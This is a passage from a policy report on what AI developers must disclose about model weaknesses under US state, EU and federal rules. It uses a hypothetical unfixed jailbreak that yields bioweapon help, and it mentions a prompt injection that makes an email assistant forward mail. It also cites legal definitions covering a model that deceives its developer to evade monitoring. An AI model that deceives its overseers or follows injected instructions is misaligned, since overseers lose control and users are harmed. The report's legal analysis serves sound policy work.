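E's model stays vulnerable for ten days after the technique becomes public because E ignored the report for more than three weeks. The embargo gave E the same chance it gave C and D, but E responded only because its customers asked questions.

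The cloud platforms can put a classifier in front of the copies of F's model that they host, which protects against misuse by people who lack the hardware or skill to run the model themselves. Neither the platforms nor F can do anything about the copies that people have already downloaded.

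## What must be reported by law, and does that cover known weaknesses?

In the invented case, Developer E left a report unanswered for more than three weeks, which probably would not have broken any law. California, New York and the European Union all require AI companies to tell the authorities about certain events, but usually only after somebody has been hurt or attacked.

### Four laws and their triggers

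| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | To whom, and how fast | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 1, 2026 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | A yearly summary without names, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | A yearly summary without names, starting in 2028 |
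| EU AI Act, since August 2, 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" | Nothing automatically |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | A vulnerability that attackers are using, or a severe security incident | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, with a first warning within 24 hours | Affected users get a warning |

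Both state laws define a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Businesses that only build on someone else's model have no duty to report, according to a law firm's summary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. New York can fine a large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the section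 on fines doesn't mention them.

The two states share a definition of a critical safety incident, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out in four parts. Three of them require harm: death or injury because an outsider gained access to the model's weights, death or injury because the developer lost control of the model, and actual harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed ways this could happen.

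The fourth part applies even if no one is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, which is where a developer is most likely to see such behavior. Jailbreaks don't fit either, because the user gets around the safeguards and the model need not deceive anyone.

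An earlier text of New York's law had a broader list of reportable incidents, which included the unauthorized use of a frontier model and a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls," according to National Law Review. A universal jailbreak could plausibly have counted as such a failure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but it was criticized in an accompanying memorandum for imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity." The amendments of March 27, 2026 replaced the list with California's definition. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* points out that Illinois and Connecticut have since passed laws that describe a catastrophe in much the same way.

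The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold of harm for reporting. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no fixed deadline for developers of general-purpose models, but a voluntary code of practice gives them between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on the harm. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Separate reporting rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those were due to start on the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for systems like applicant-screening software.

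Of the four laws, the Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering a weakness itself. A manufacturer has to report a vulnerability once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission, even if the damage was small. Unlike the other three laws, the Act also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves.

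But the Act applies to products, such as installed programs and connected devices. A coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer probably counts, while a chatbot available only through a website generally doesn't. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability under the Act, since the person typing it is usually logged in to their own account. A prompt injection that steals a user's files fits the definition much better.

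From December 11, 2027, the same law will require manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed. If publishing immediately would do more harm than good, they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. Silent fixes to coding agents sold in the EU should then become much harder to justify.

### A jailbreak still unfixed after 60 days

Suppose that on January 4, 2027, when all four laws apply, a researcher privately reports to a large American developer a universal jailbreak that makes its newest chatbot give detailed help with biological weapons. The developer confirms the report, but on March 5, 60 days later, it still has no fix and has found no sign that anyone else knows the technique. The table shows whether the developer would have to report the jailbreak then, and how the answer would change if things got worse.

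| What the developer knows | California and New York | EU AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak works, with no known misuse | No | No | No |
| A stranger has used it to get weapon instructions | No | No | Possibly, if the chatbot is part of a covered product |
| An attack that relied on those instructions kills three people | Probably not | Yes | Possibly, as above |
| The attack seriously injures 60 people | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as above |

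The second row is the most worrying because the police might still be able to stop the stranger. Both states have a faster rule for emergencies, which gives a developer 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury to the police or another suitable authority. But that rule also applies only to a critical safety incident. Nothing that meets that definition has happened yet, so the rule doesn't require a report, though most developers would surely call the police anyway.

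In the third row, the three deaths are far below the state threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law's text doesn't clearly support treating them as a catastrophic risk that materialized on a small scale, though a lawyer could argue for that reading.

Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer would probably break this rule if it announced on March 5 that it knew of no way around its biological safeguards, but it could lawfully say nothing. It has to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially changed model, so it can go months without publishing anything about a jailbreak reported a week after a release. When it does publish a summary, it may redact details to protect public safety, but it must describe, where it safely can,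 what kind of information it removed and why.

An employee worried about the delay could turn to California law, which protects certain employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. A developer can't use a contract to stop them from reporting this. The researcher who found the jailbreak isn't an employee, so this protection wouldn't override a non-disclosure agreement they signed to join a bounty program.

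In Europe, the AI Office might hear about the jailbreak through the code of practice. A developer that has signed the code is supposed to send the office an updated safety report when its reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable no longer hold. A universal jailbreak that has gone unfixed for two months could well qualify. But the developer decides whether it does, and users wouldn't see the full report.

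Lawmakers had some good reasons to require reports only after harm. British government testers have found a way around the safeguards of every model they have tested, so a duty to report every jailbreak would overwhelm a state office with minor cases. An office that collected working jailbreak prompts would also have to keep them from leaking.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The law could require a developer to tell officials that a jailbreak exists, without sharing the prompt, if the jailbreak gives serious help with weapons of mass destruction and remains unfixed 60 days after someone reported it to the developer. Officials could then ask what was delaying the fix and whether other companies' models had the same weakness. The 60 days should run from the report to the developer, because starting the count only when the developer confirmed the jailbreak would give the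 developer a reason not to investigate.

Until lawmakers adopt something like this, the public depends on what companies choose to disclose. None of the known break-ins during Irregular's tests appears to have been a critical safety incident, since nobody was reported hurt. OpenAI still published its account six days after learning of its case, which is within California's 15-day deadline but slower than New York's 72 hours. Google took seven weeks, which would have missed both deadlines. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip, which would have missed New York's. The comparison is a little harsh, because the legal deadlines are for confidential reports, which take less preparation than a public account.

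### Gold Eagle

The US government has also set up a clearinghouse, but for software flaws. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the National Cyber Director. It is meant to keep groups from duplicating each other's software scans, check the flaws they find, decide which are most urgent and help distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily. The White House announced it on July 14, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*.

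The order refers to "software vulnerabilities." Gold Eagle is meant to handle the many flaws that AI finds in ordinary programs, so a bug in a coding agent's program code would qualify, but a jailbreak, such as the unfixed one in the invented case, wouldn't.

Gold Eagle could still affect reports about AI models because it relies on CERT/CC. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that CISA's existing disclosure program already took in reports through CERT/CC's VINCE platform. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's alert, says Gold Eagle checks reports and removes duplicates before the flaws are disclosed through VINCE. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts to run a program of this size, and that reports could wait weeks or months. If the same analysts also handle reports about jailbreaks and prompt injections, those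 reports could also wait longer.

Moussouris also thinks the program can prevent duplicate scanning only among the groups that join, because researchers elsewhere will keep scanning what they like and reporting to whoever maintains the software. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, expects most people to go to the vendor first and to use the clearinghouse only when a flaw needs national coordination. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for the clearinghouse and would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already put in charge of this work.

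Some of these critics have a stake in the matter; Chainguard, for instance, has launched its own coordination project. But their doubts about capacity are reasonable, and the government has released little that would answer them. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and prioritizing vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. Moussouris wants the Treasury to record a baseline now, since otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether the program helped.

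A collection of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for attackers. Moussouris asks why they would break into a thousand separate projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place." When the program launched, the administration hadn't explained how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run the program day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

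Legal risk may make companies hesitate to share what they know. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports that a cybersecurity lawyer warned that banks submitting vulnerabilities could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies that share some kinds of security information with the government, but it was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and whether it covered everything Gold Eagle does was uncertain. Mayer Brown (2026) noted that it was also unclear in July whether software companies that joined would have to promise to write patches. Without such a promise, the clearinghouse can tell vendors which flaws are most urgent but can't make them write patches.

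Even the skeptics see some use for the program. Moussouris says it would be valuable if it confirmed findings before they reached overworked maintainers and sent each fix to everyone affected. Lorenc thinks the government is well placed to warn people about a flaw and tell them what to do. It may know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and so which hospitals or power companies most need the advice. It would be similarly well placed to warn people about a prompt injection in a widely used AI agent, if Gold Eagle were to accept one.

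### Flaws the government keeps for itself

Governments also find software flaws, and they don't always want them fixed. An intelligence agency can use a secret vulnerability to spy on a foreign target, but everyone else who runs the same software stays exposed. US officials weigh these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

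An agency that finds an undisclosed vulnerability submits it to the NSA, which handles the paperwork. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. If they disagree about what to do, a board with members from about ten departments and agencies, including Homeland Security, Commerce and the CIA, decides. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how useful it is for intelligence. If the board chooses disclosure, the vendor should normally hear within seven business days. Each year, the board has to reconsider any flaw it has decided to keep secret.

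The public can't tell how often the government decides to keep a vulnerability secret. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has said that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023, ten of which had first gone through the process in earlier years. It didn't say how many the government was keeping secret.

It is unclear whether this process covers weaknesses in AI models. The charter is older than today's chatbots, and it excludes misuse of a product's existing features. A jailbreak could fall under that exclusion, since the attacker only types into a chat window. A prompt injection that makes a foreign ministry's email assistant forward its mail would more plausibly count as a vulnerability, and it would be as useful to a spy as any software vulnerability. The charter also exempts information covered by agreements with outside partners, which might include what government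 testers learn under a confidentiality agreement with a developer.

In the public examples so far, officials have helped fix weaknesses, as CAISI did with Anthropic's classifiers. But the June order gives a larger part in testing AI to the NSA, which both protects and attacks computer systems. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

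The order directs officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate." It doesn't require them to report every weakness they find to the developer, or to warn other companies whose models have the same one. A developer that offers early access could ask for an agreement that commits officials to reporting every weakness to it, but its rivals would have no such agreement to rely on.
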